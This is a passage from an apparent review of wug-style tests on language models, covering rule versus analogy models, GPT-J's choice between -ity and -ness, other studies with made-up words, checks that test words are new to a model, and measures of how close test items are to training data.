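In the first row, exp(−1) is 0.368, so the two -ity words together contribute 0.736, only slightly more than the single closer -ness word. When words are weighted by frequency and the -ness word is ten times as common, it contributes far more than the two -ity words combined.

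Frequency moves both models' predictions in the same direction, so a network sensitive to word frequency is not necessarily using analogy. Distance affects them differently. In the third row, moving the -ness word further away raises the analogy model's share for -ity from 55% to 84%, while the rule's reliability stays at 67% because the rule still covers the word. The real rule model is less rigid because it also has narrower rules, and a word that moves away may fall outside some of them.

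### Albright and Hayes's islands of reliability

An island of reliability is a group of similar-sounding words in which a change applies more consistently than usual. English verbs that end in a voiceless fricative form one, because they are all regular. After training on 4,253 English verbs, the Minimal Generalization Learner has a general rule for the regular past tense and a rule with even higher confidence for this group. It therefore predicts that "blafed" will sound especially good as the past tense of a made-up verb such as blafe.

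Albright and Hayes used their program to choose the test verbs. They began with combinations of common English sounds, so that no verb would be odd in the way ploamph is, and picked four kinds:

| Expected to sound especially good as | Examples |
|---|---|
| Regular only | blafe, wiss, tesh |
| Irregular only | spling, gleed, fleep |
| Both | bize, rife, dize |
| Neither | gude, nung, shilk |

In one experiment, people heard a verb in a short dialogue and supplied its past tense. In a second, they also rated two or three possible past tenses from 1 to 7. Albright and Hayes compared the results with the program's scores for 41 verbs. The scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones. They correlated less with how often people volunteered each form, at 0.695 for regular forms and 0.333 for irregular ones.

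A theory with a single regular rule, such as Prasada and Pinker's, has difficulty explaining the result for regular forms, because the rule would apply equally well to every verb. The theory could still account for the result if "splinged" sounds bad only because "splung" sounds good. Albright and Hayes tested this and found that competition from irregular forms could not explain the whole effect.

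Graded answers are therefore weak evidence for analogy, because a purely rule-based model also predicts them if it has several rules of different reliability that produce the same ending.

Albright and Hayes also ran a purely analogical model on the same verbs, and it did worse. It sometimes favoured an implausible form because of a single very similar verb. It also missed patterns that depend on one abstract property, which makes sense given that it measures distance between whole words. For example, "blafe" and "miss" both end in a voiceless fricative but differ in nearly everything else, so "miss" contributes little to the sum of similarities.

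This result counts against one analogy program, and analogy programs differ. Eddington had used another, Analogical Modeling of Language, to defend analogy, but Albright and Hayes report that they found no settings at which it correlated well with their data. Their own model also had adjustable parts, and it fitted the human data best with one component switched off. They had added that component to stop the model from accepting forms like "prant" for pran. People had rated such forms surprisingly highly, which Albright and Hayes suspect was an artefact.

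In a later study by Rácz and colleagues, the two models performed almost equally well. People chose between a regular and an irregular past tense for 256 made-up verbs, all from families in which real English verbs vary. The study then compared pairs of verbs, one given a regular answer and the other an irregular one, and measured how often each model scored the regular form higher for the first verb than for the second. The rule model scored 0.59 and the analogy model 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Each model explained some choices that the other did not. For *splive*, the analogy model gave the regular form a score of 0.57 and the rule model 0.73, but people chose it only 42% of the time.

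Rácz and colleagues separated the models by changing what people had heard. Participants played a word game with an automated partner that preferred certain past tenses, then chose past tenses for other verbs. When the researchers added the partner's forms to each model's stored words, only the analogy model predicted how people's choices shifted. The same design would suit a neural network, because a researcher can train it on a few extra words and see whether the rule model or the analogy model predicts how its choices shift.

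### GPT-J on 200 made-up adjectives

In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Hofmann and colleagues used four adjective endings. Adjectives in -able and -ish form their nouns regularly, while those in -ive and -ous vary. For each ending, a program generated 50 made-up adjectives. None of these adjectives, nor the two possible nouns for each, appeared in the Pile.

Hofmann and colleagues trained a type-based and a token-based version of both the rule model and the analogy model, four in total. They trained each one on all the real adjectives in the Pile that had these endings and whose -ity or -ness noun also appeared there.

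GPT-J does not choose between endings, but it assigns a probability to any continuation of a text. It processes a word as a series of pieces, so Hofmann and colleagues added up the logarithms of the probabilities of the pieces:

log P(noun | prompt) = Σ_k log P(piece_k | prompt, earlier pieces)

They counted the noun with the higher total as GPT-J's choice. They used 12 prompts because the wording of a prompt can change the result. Some asked for a noun ("Turn the given adjective into a noun"), some gave only the adjective and an arrow, and four did not contain the adjective. This gave 600 choices for each ending.

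The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J. An asterisk marks a figure significantly lower than the best in its row.

| Ending | Made-up example | Nouns in the Pile, -ity / -ness | Rule, types | Rule, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
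| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8%* | 66.2% | 62.2%* | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7%* | 61.3%* | 61.0%* | 70.3% |

The first two rows are identical across all four models, because every model chose -ity for all the -able words and -ness for all the -ish words.

The models do not all form the same noun from the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule model gives -ity whether it counts types or tokens, because its most confident rule for this word adds -ity after -tive. The type-based analogy model also gives -ity, since real adjectives in -lative have 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness. But some of the closest words have very common nouns in -ness. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times. The token-based analogy model therefore gives "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

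### How strong the case for analogy is

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy "provides a much better match" than rules for the variable endings. The token-based analogy model does have the highest figure in both rows, but its lead for -ive is small. It matches GPT-J 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the token-based rule model. This difference is not significant and, with 50 adjectives, amounts to about one word per prompt. The type-based rule model, at 65.8%, is significantly worse than the analogy model but only 0.4 percentage points behind the token-based rule model, so whether a difference reaches significance should carry little weight here.

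The evidence from -ous is better. The analogy model scores 70.3% and the best rule model 65.7%, a significant difference, but one of only two or three words out of 50. Using 12 prompts per word makes the measurement of each word steadier but doesn't add words. A repeat of the experiment would be more informative with several hundred adjectives, chosen because the models disagree about them. In this test set the models agreed on 54% of the -ive and -ous adjectives, so at most 46 of the 100 could favour one model over another.

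The analogy model's advantage also depends on counting tokens. When every word counts once, the rule model matches GPT-J better than the analogy model does, by 65.8% to 62.2% for -ive and by 65.7% to 61.0% for -ous. The results therefore support the fairly specific claim that GPT-J behaves somewhat more like a learner that compares new words with stored ones and gives common words more weight. They are weaker evidence about rules and analogy in general. Even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about three choices in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing.

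Hofmann and colleagues overstate their results when they say they have eliminated the possibility that GPT-J forms all these nouns by rule. They tested only one rule model, which predicted GPT-J less well than the analogy model did, at least for -ous. A rule model that used meaning as well as sound, or handled frequency differently, might do better.

### Frequency effects in the regular endings

GPT-J could still use rules for the regular endings and analogy for the others, much as Prasada and Pinker proposed for people. Made-up words cannot test this, because the rule and analogy models give the same answers for -ish. Hofmann and colleagues therefore extended the test to 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings.

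The first check compared GPT-J's preferences with how often each noun appears in the Pile. For 89.5% of the adjectives, GPT-J preferred the more common noun. The figure was 99.9% for adjectives ending in -less and 78.8% for those ending in -ous. For -ive it was 84.2%, well above the roughly 65% that always guessing -ity would give, so GPT-J must have stored a lot about particular nouns.

They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

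confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not occur)

If GPT-J uses a rule to form all nouns in -ishness, its confidence in a particular noun should not depend on how often it has seen that noun. Hofmann and colleagues compared nouns that occur up to ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns for all ten adjective endings and with all 12 prompts. The difference in confidence was smallest for the most regular endings and larger where -ity and -ness compete. A measure of that competition, which is zero when every adjective with a given ending takes the same noun form, accounted for 75% of the variation in the difference.

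Hofmann and colleagues infer that GPT-J handles none of the ten endings by rule. The frequency effect is good evidence against the traditional theory in which a speaker who has a rule does not store its results. But a network could store every noun it has seen and still use a rule for the ones it hasn't. Hofmann and colleagues mention this possibility in their introduction, and the frequency test does not exclude it, because GPT-J had seen all the nouns in the test. The smaller effect for regular endings does not exclude it either, since stored nouns would make less difference where a reliable rule already gave a confident answer.

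GPT-J's answers on new -ish adjectives show a hint of analogy. With one prompt it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although no noun in -ishity occurs in the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that parts of the word before the suffix influenced the choice, which would not happen under a rule about -ish. These are only two choices out of 600, so the evidence is weak.

### People and GPT-4 on the same adjectives

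Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers which noun they preferred, with 11 people judging each adjective, and took the majority choice as the human answer.

| Ending | Rule, types | Rule, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 72.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
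| -ous | 56.0% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 40.0% |

The type-based analogy model came closest to people. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise from the number of different words that show a pattern, while the two language models give too much weight to how often each word occurs. They also found that people rate rare real words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than those without. GPT-J gave such words no advantage.

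The human answers for -ive and -ous are an unreliable standard, though. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.899 for -ish but only 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous. A different group of 11 people could easily have produced a different majority for many of the words, so a model could match this group poorly and still resemble people in general.

The University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, presents the results as evidence that language models generalise in a surprisingly human-like way. The similarity is that people and language models both seem to use analogy for these nouns. On the variable endings, though, GPT-J's and GPT-4's choices were further from people's than those of any of the four simple models.

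GPT-4 was the only newer model tested, and the results were mixed. Its training text is not public, so Hofmann and colleagues had to compare it with rule and analogy models trained on the Pile, and they prompted it directly to choose a noun. For -ous, the token-based analogy model agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of the adjectives and the token-based rule model on 76%, a difference of two words. For -ive, the best of the four models agreed with it only 50% of the time, which is chance level. So the description that fits GPT-J best does not fit GPT-4 for one of the two endings that matter. Both GPT-J and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the choice between -ity and -ness is a small part of English, so the conclusion may not hold more widely, though the method should work for any model with public training data.

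### A pattern across categories

In the study of adjectives, each stored word was an example of the pattern. A learner can also pick up a pattern that holds across categories, such as that objects with the same name have the same shape. A child who has learned this and sees one "zull" will expect other zulls to have that shape. Psychologists call such a generalisation about categories an overhypothesis.

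Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models learn an overhypothesis. The models had between 3.4 and 25.6 million weights and learned from artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The three made-up adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Every blicket in the text is mundi, but its colour and texture vary. Each of the 31 other nouns also has a fixed shape and a varying colour and texture. Cacioli did 120 training runs, one for each combination of eight versions of the text, three model sizes and five random seeds.

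Cacioli used an explicit statistical model for a different purpose, to check that the training text contained the pattern to be learned. Fitted to the text, the model estimates a number that is close to zero when each category keeps to a single value of a feature. The estimate was 0.005 for the regular text and 0.78 for a scrambled version in which the stable feature differed from noun to noun, so a learner designed to find the pattern could find it.

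The language models always preferred the right one of two shape words when the noun had appeared in training. For new nouns, they scored between 51% and 52% on the regular text, where chance is 50%. Cacioli concludes that the models had memorised the examples without learning the higher-order pattern.

The score on new nouns does not support that conclusion by itself, because any learner would score about 50% on this test. The test gave a model a new noun, such as "zull", and two shape words, with nothing to indicate which shape the noun had. A learner that fully understood that names go with shapes would know that all zulls share a shape, but could only guess which one.

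The models also learned less about the trained nouns than their perfect score suggests. When Cacioli let them continue a sentence freely, models from one of the five seeds produced the right shape word 66% of the time. Models from the other four seeds usually produced a shape word, but never the right one. They had learned what kind of word belongs in that position, and enough about each noun to choose between two options, but not enough to name its shape.

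Another test used text in which some nouns had a stable texture instead of a stable shape. The models answered 98% to 100% of items about those nouns correctly when the familiar sentence pattern was present, but only 14% to 24% when given the noun alone. The sentence pattern seems to have determined which kind of feature they named. Cacioli notes that a general preference for shape words, learned from the other nouns, could also explain the low scores.

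A fairer test of the higher-order pattern gave the models one example first. After reading "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", a learner with the pattern should expect the next zull to be sallo too, but should not expect this of a different new noun. The example improved the average rank of the right shape word from 5.65 to 4.28, but it helped almost as much when the question was about a different noun, where the average rank was 4.33. So the models had become more likely to repeat a shape word they had just read, whatever the noun.

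This is better evidence of failure, but the models may have had no way to succeed. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that training adjusts, and training had never adjusted the lists for the new nouns. The new nouns produced almost identical patterns of activity inside the model, with an average similarity of 0.999 (1 is identical), compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' lists with those of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735. A model that cannot distinguish "zull" from other new nouns cannot learn from one example what shape zulls have, even if it has learned that names go with shapes.

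## Making sure that made-up words are new to a language model

Cacioli wrote all the text the models learned from, so he could be certain that "zull" was new to them. Most researchers test models that other people trained on billions or trillions of words of public text, so they have to check whether a made-up word is new. A word can be missing from every English dictionary and still be in the training text as a username, a typing error, a word in another language or an example in an article about the wug test.

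### Nonsense words in GPT-2's training text

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) had access to that text. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, they searched it for two kinds of word that psychologists usually assume a learner has never met, as part of a set of analyses called RAVEN.

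One kind of made-up word is the regularised form of an irregular verb, such as "thinked". Psychologists have long treated such forms as a child's own creations, because adults supposedly don't say them. McCoy and colleagues took 92 irregular English verbs, leaving out any whose regularised form is also a common word (such as "leaded"), and found the regularised forms of all 92 in GPT-2's training text. So when GPT-2 wrote "We builded a bath", it could have been repeating a word it had seen in training.

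Another kind of made-up word is the short nonsense word, such as wug. McCoy and colleagues listed 1,339 nonsense words made of a consonant, a vowel and a consonant. All of them were in the training text, because the text includes a list of every possible three-letter sequence. The plurals of 765 of them (57%) were there too.

A model may not learn a word that occurs only once in billions of words, so GPT-2 may not have memorised these plurals. But a researcher who used them in a test couldn't tell whether it had. Longer made-up words are less likely to have appeared in the training data, because there are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings but only 17,576 three-letter ones, few enough to list on a web page.

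McCoy and colleagues also reversed the wug test by having the model make up the words. They let GPT-2 write freely and picked out the words that appeared nowhere in its training text. It had formed 96% of these words correctly, compared with 99% of the new words in text by people, and it chose correctly between -s and -es in 72 of 74 new plurals. In a few cases the stem was also absent from the training text and came from earlier in the same passage, as when GPT-2 turned "LHAW" into "LHAWs". They take this as a sign that it was combining parts, since it had no earlier experience of LHAW from which to judge what the word resembled. In another passage it turned "torero" (bullfighter) into "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", apparently by analogy with the forms of the verb "tear". Words found this way are certain to be new, but a tester cannot control how different they are from known words,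 because the model chooses them.

### Generating and filtering the words

Test builders usually generate candidate words with a program that follows the language's spelling patterns. Without this precaution, a model might fail only because it could not handle a strange string, a possibility that Prasada and Pinker also had to rule out.

Wuggy, a common program for making up words, starts from a real word and replaces some parts of its syllables with others that occur in similar positions. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) gave it 63,975 English words and generated ten candidates from each, keeping two-thirds of the syllable parts unchanged. The candidates included "sweadles" and "rehotes".

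UniPseudo, which Hofmann and colleagues used to make adjectives like "cormasive", builds a new string a few letters at a time, according to which letters tend to follow which in a list of words. Given a list of adjectives ending in -ive, it produces made-up adjectives ending in -ive. Wuggy keeps most of one real word, so its output is more likely than UniPseudo's to be close to a particular word in the model's training data.

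The next step is to remove real words and strings very close to them. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with made-up words, filtered out real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable runs of consonants. Gupta and colleagues used a stricter filter, removing every candidate that was within one letter change of a dictionary entry, shared a stem with one or sounded like one. Checking the sound matters because a model could easily treat a string like "phrend" as a misspelling of "friend", even though they differ by several letters.

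Removing neighbours prevents a model from succeeding by copying what it knows about one very similar word. But a test with graded distances needs some near words, so its builder should keep them and record how near they are.

The builder then searches the training text for each remaining word and for every answer the model might give, including wrong ones, as Hofmann and colleagues did for GPT-J. If "cormasiveness" occurred in the text and "cormasivity" did not, the model could prefer the first from memory.

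### How the model cuts a word into pieces

A made-up word that passes all these checks still reaches the model in familiar pieces. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list. The list depends mainly on how often strings occur, so the splits often don't match units of meaning or grammar.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how GPT-4o splits made-up Italian words. "Mesetta" becomes "mes" and "etta", which is a real Italian ending meaning "small". "Silargloipe" becomes "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of an Italian word. The first word gives the model a clue that the second does not, so the two are not equally new to it.

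Tokenization also affects which words count as similar. "Hack" and "quack" look alike, but McCoy and colleagues note that GPT-2 receives "hack" as one token and "quack" as "qu" and "ack", so the words share no token. A distance measured only in letters would miss this. The test builder should run every candidate word through the tokenizer, record the tokens, and check whether the ending being tested is a separate token.

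It is less clear how much the cuts matter in practice. Chen and colleagues asked five models which of two made-up words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and compared their answers with those of 60 native speakers. The models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. FastText, a simpler program that represents a word by all its overlapping groups of letters, agreed 66.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain the difference, but did not test this. The comparison favours fastText, because the original experimenters had used it to choose the word pairs. People split roughly 70 to 30 on a typical pair, so even a model that always gave the majority answer would agree with individuals only about 70% of the time.

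In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in ChatGPT's accuracy between made-up words split into few tokens (the pieces of text a model receives) and those split into many. This is some evidence that the number of tokens doesn't matter, but a word could still be easy or hard depending on which tokens it contains.

### When the training text is closed

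Most companies do not publish their models' training text, so outside testers cannot search it. They can still search the public web and open collections of web text. Finding a word there is a good reason to drop it, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the word is new. It also helps to generate fresh, fairly long words for each test and keep them unpublished until the test is over, since words such as "wug", "gling" and "ploamph" are already in print, along with discussions of their plurals and past tenses. If possible, the tester should also run the same items on a model whose training text is public, to see whether the result holds.

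Another option is to use real words that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words with the year each first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Defines the word alone, before / after cutoff | Defines it after one example sentence, before / after cutoff |
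|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% |

The large drop in the first column suggests that the models had memorised many of the older definitions, although the newer words could also be harder for other reasons. The scores after the cutoff are above zero, perhaps because a reader can work out what some new words mean from their parts. Some dates may also be wrong. Of the dates that Kim and colleagues could check against those from professional dictionary makers, 90% were within a year, so it would be sensible to leave a gap of a year or more after the cutoff.

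Words coined after a model's training cutoff are useful for testing whether the model can understand a new word. They are less useful for testing whether it applies rules or relies on analogy with words it knows, because people build new words from familiar parts and a tester can't control how closely each one resembles existing words.

### The first wug tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

Weissweiler and colleagues gave ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) made-up words in four languages and asked it for past tenses in English and Tamil, plurals in German, and various inflected forms in Turkish.

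Researchers tested ChatGPT on made-up words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. They made the English verbs by changing one or two letters of short irregular verbs, and generated the German nouns with UniPseudo. They dropped 26 of the 200 German nouns, mainly because the plural was already a German word. For Tamil, they recombined syllables of real verbs and checked the results against a dictionary. A single annotator wrote the Turkish words, whose correct forms follow strictly from their sounds. In the other three languages, native speakers inflected the words, and ChatGPT's answer counted as correct if it was among their five most common answers.

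| Language | Made-up words | People who supplied answers | ChatGPT, best prompt | Best specialised program | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 28 | 82.8% | 100% | 87.6% |
| German | 174 | 21 | 88.9% | 94.3% | 88% |
| Tamil | 123 | 5 | 43.4% | 63.3% | 43.9% |
| Turkish | 10 | 1 | 59.0% | 68.0% | – |

The specialised programs had learned only to inflect words. The Turkish row covers the simplest of four tasks. In the other three, which mostly required turning one inflected form into another, ChatGPT averaged 31% at best. The table also somewhat overstates ChatGPT's performance because it gives the best result from six kinds of prompt. Its English score was as low as 58.4% with another prompt.

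The specialised program's perfect English score is less impressive than it looks, because the most common human answer was regular for every verb. A program that always added -ed, with the right spelling, would also have scored 100%. ChatGPT surely knew the regular ending, but many of its mistakes came from replacing the made-up verb with a real one, for example "fried" as the past tense of fride and "blushed" for blus. Weissweiler and colleagues call this a real-word bias. It was strongest in English and German, the languages for which ChatGPT had the most training text.

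The made-up English verbs were within a letter or two of real ones, which may have encouraged the bias. Not all of them were new, either. ChatGPT gave "did" as the past tense of "dedo", which is the Spanish word for "finger" and so must be common in any large multilingual text. Checking candidates against an English word list does not catch such words.

Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Morphology Matters*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 of Berko's questions in six other languages. GPT-4 translated the questions, and native speakers corrected them and adapted the made-up words to each language. A native speaker, usually one per language, then rated each answer from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as correct, and a 3 counted only if the model's answer matched the speaker's own.

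| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 87% | 91% |
| French | 52% | 87% |
| Spanish | 78% | 70% |
| Romanian | 56% | 65% |
| Portuguese | 56% | 74% |
| German | 66% | 62% |

Dang and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in languages with less predictable word forms, while a language's share of the training text made no significant difference. There is reason to be cautious about this result, because much of it depends on Vietnamese.

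Vietnamese words do not change form, so a model could often be right by repeating the made-up word unchanged. In the other five languages, the two models' average accuracy ranged only from 60.5% to 74%.

The errors suggest that Berko's words were not new to the models. When asked in Vietnamese for the past tense of Berko's verb "bing", a model answered "binged", with an English ending. Dang and colleagues attribute such errors to the dominance of English in the training text, and possibly to the original wug test being in it. The real-word bias also appeared again in German, where the plural given for "tass" was "Tassen", the plural of the word for "cup".

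The two studies' German results also show how much the scoring matters. In the earlier study, ChatGPT scored 86% with a similar prompt. That score falls to 62%, close to what Dang and colleagues found, if only the most common human answer counts as correct.

### Words one consonant away from real ones

By 2025, models were doing about as well as people on a simple plural test. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models and 160 people in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 40 native speakers per language. They used 30 made-up nouns per language and fixed the correct plurals in advance. People got 84.8% right in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish.

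BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, failed almost completely, giving answers such as "tree". The other five models did not differ significantly from people overall, but did better than people in English. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish.

These scores are weak evidence about whether the models have a rule. Pantelidou and colleagues made every noun by changing the first consonant of a real one. The English ones included "bocket" and "rospital". A model that knows "hospitals" can produce "rospitals" by analogy. Gupta and colleagues' filter would have removed both words.

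One item, "sungus", is more informative because the regular plural rule and the most similar real word, "fungus", lead to different answers. The expected plural was "sunguses", but both people and models sometimes gave "sungi", following "fungi". The test scored this as a mistake, although it is one of the few answers in the test that show how the person or model arrived at them.

Pantelidou and colleagues found that the number of speakers of a language predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did, the opposite of what Dang and colleagues' results suggest. Pantelidou and colleagues used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they could not measure. Neither study can settle the question, because one covered four languages and the other six, and they measured complexity differently. The particular test words may matter as much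 as either factor. In Catalan, for instance, both people and models often missed a spelling change that some plurals required.

### Extending a pattern and holding back

Knowing a pattern includes knowing where it does not apply. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in seven models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4.

Coercion here means reinterpreting a word to fit its sentence, as when "she drank the bottle" makes people think of the contents. Four sentences first established that a made-up noun, such as "glempkit", was a container, or that another, such as "tropmir", was a substance. The model then chose between a sentence that treated the container as its contents ("he sipped the glempkit") and one that treated the substance as a container ("he chipped the tropmir"). Two human annotators preferred the first kind in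 94% of the 60 pairs. GPT-5.4 did so in 75% and Qwen3-32B in 85%, but the other models did so in only 49% to 65%. The two sentences in each pair have different verbs, and the familiar version of the test used only six verb pairs, so the preference could partly be for the verbs.

Preemption means avoiding a form because people always use another one in its place. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat", and they have heard "the cat that was asleep" instead. In a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people extended this restriction to made-up adjectives that begin with a-. Bonial and colleagues gave models 40 items with familiar a- adjectives and 40 with made-up ones. The table shows how often people and GPT-5.4 put each kind of adjective before the noun.

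| Adjective | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a- (asleep) | 20% | 22.5% |
| Familiar, without a- (sleeping) | 78% | 95% |
| Made-up, with a- (asneld) | 62% | 75% |
| Made-up, without a- (blelming) | 88% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 behaves much like people with familiar words, but it doesn't show the restriction with made-up ones. The difference between 75% and 65% is about four items out of 40 and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the 26-point gap that people show in the other direction. A test with only familiar words would have suggested that the model had learned a general restriction.

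Bonial and colleagues also asked the models directly which class each made-up adjective belonged to, and the models were nearly always right. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the class but do not use it when choosing a sentence. This seems plausible, although the models could have sorted the words by first letter alone, without knowing how a-adjectives behave. The comparison with people is also loose, because people produced their own sentences while GPT-5.4 chose between two it was given.

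The results were less clear-cut for verbs. English allows "sold her sister the document" but hardly "dragged her sister the document". GPT-5.4 kept some of this distinction with made-up verbs, choosing this word order for 32.5% of verbs of giving and 20% of verbs of moving. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it exactly 50% of the time for both. DeepSeek may not have been judging the sentences at all, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders, and a model that always picked the first option would get the same score.

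### What the wug tests controlled

| Study | Newest model | How the researchers made the words | Distance from real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weissweiler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Changed letters, UniPseudo, recombined syllables | One or two letters in English, otherwise not reported |
| Dang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Adapted Berko's words | Not reported |
| Pantelidou and colleagues | Grok 3 and others | Changed the first consonant | One consonant throughout |
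| Bonial and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Invented words that did not suggest real ones | Not reported |

None of these studies followed Prasada and Pinker in comparing made-up words that resemble real ones with made-up words that don't, and none could search the training text of the main models it tested. Models that score well on bocket and rospital could therefore still do much worse on words like ploamph. Nobody has ruled this out for the newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.4, which is no longer current.

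### Building a new word as a vector

If a model's weights are public, researchers can give it an input that is certain to be new, even if its training text is closed. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) made up new vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and tested whether three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families wrote "a" or "an" before them.

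Kim and Lee first had to find where a token's vector records whether the word begins with a vowel sound. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on roughly 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". The classifiers got all 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, so they had learned the sound and not only the first letter. Each classifier defines a direction in the space of vectors, written **d**. After Kim and Lee removed that direction from all the vectors, a second classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

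To make a new word, they drew a random vector **z** with the same average and spread as the vectors of real tokens. They removed its component along **d** and added back an amount α of their choice:

**z**′ = **z** − (**z** · **d**) **d**

**z**(α) = **z**′ + α**d**

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with **d** = (1, 0) and **z** = (3, 2). Removing the component along **d** leaves (0, 2). With α = −1 the new word is (−1, 2), and with α = 1 it is (1, 2). The two versions differ only in the number that stands for the first sound.

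Kim and Lee made 500 such words and gave each one 30 values of α. They put each vector into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked for an English translation, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". All three models strongly preferred "a" when α was at the average for consonant words. They preferred "an" when α was at the average for vowel words, but less strongly, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English. Similar experiments in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, with one model per language, also shifted the models' choices.

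The models cannot have memorised an article for these words. Overall similarity doesn't explain the behaviour very well either, since the two versions of a word differ along only one direction. The behaviour is close to a rule that depends on a single feature, although Kim and Lee do not claim that the model applies a symbolic rule.

Kim and Lee's method also avoids the problem with Cacioli's new nouns, which the models could hardly tell apart. Its vectors resemble those of trained tokens and differ from one another.

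Changing α had only a weak and inconsistent effect when Kim and Lee instead asked the models whether the same nouns began with a vowel sound. A tester who relied on that question would have concluded that the models had not learned the pattern. Conversely, the models classified the a-adjectives correctly but did not follow the restriction. A test should therefore measure the behaviour directly rather than rely on a model's description of it.

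Because a vector has no spelling, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can infer the first sound of a new word from its written form. A tokenizer splits a real new word into several familiar tokens, and the model has to infer the sound from them, whereas Kim and Lee supplied the sound directly. Their test shows that the models can apply the a/an pattern to a new vector, but a model could pass it and still choose the wrong article for an unfamiliar written word.

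## Measuring how close test items are to the training data

An item can be certain to be new and still closely resemble something the model has learned, so a tester also needs a number for how close each test item is to the training data. Prasada and Pinker counted rhymes, which works for short verbs but not for questions, photographs or molecules. A more general method is to compare the test item with every training item and keep the highest similarity:

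closeness(t) = max over training items x of s(t, x)

Here t is the test item and s is the tester's chosen measure of similarity. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing s.

### Three common measures

Edit distance counts the letter changes between two items, such as "dalk" and "walk" in the example of three learners. A tester can also count changed words. Either way, every change counts the same, however much it matters. "Who won the 2018 final" is one word away from "who won the 2019 final", although the answers may well differ.

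The equivalent for images is to compare two pictures pixel by pixel, but a slight shift or change of colour can produce a large pixel distance between two copies of the same photograph. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search for copies of test images in a collection of 80 million small images. Pixel distance caught the exact copies but could miss near-duplicates, so the search also used two measures of visual similarity.

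For longer texts, testers can count the word sequences, such as runs of three words, that a test item shares with a training item. This measure misses rewordings. For example, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) gives the test question "where are the cones in the eye located" and the training question "where are cone cells located in the eye". Of the six runs of three words in the test question, only "in the eye" also occurs in the training question.

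Similarity in a model's internal representation can catch rewordings. A network converts each input into a vector, and inputs with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Testers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

s(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

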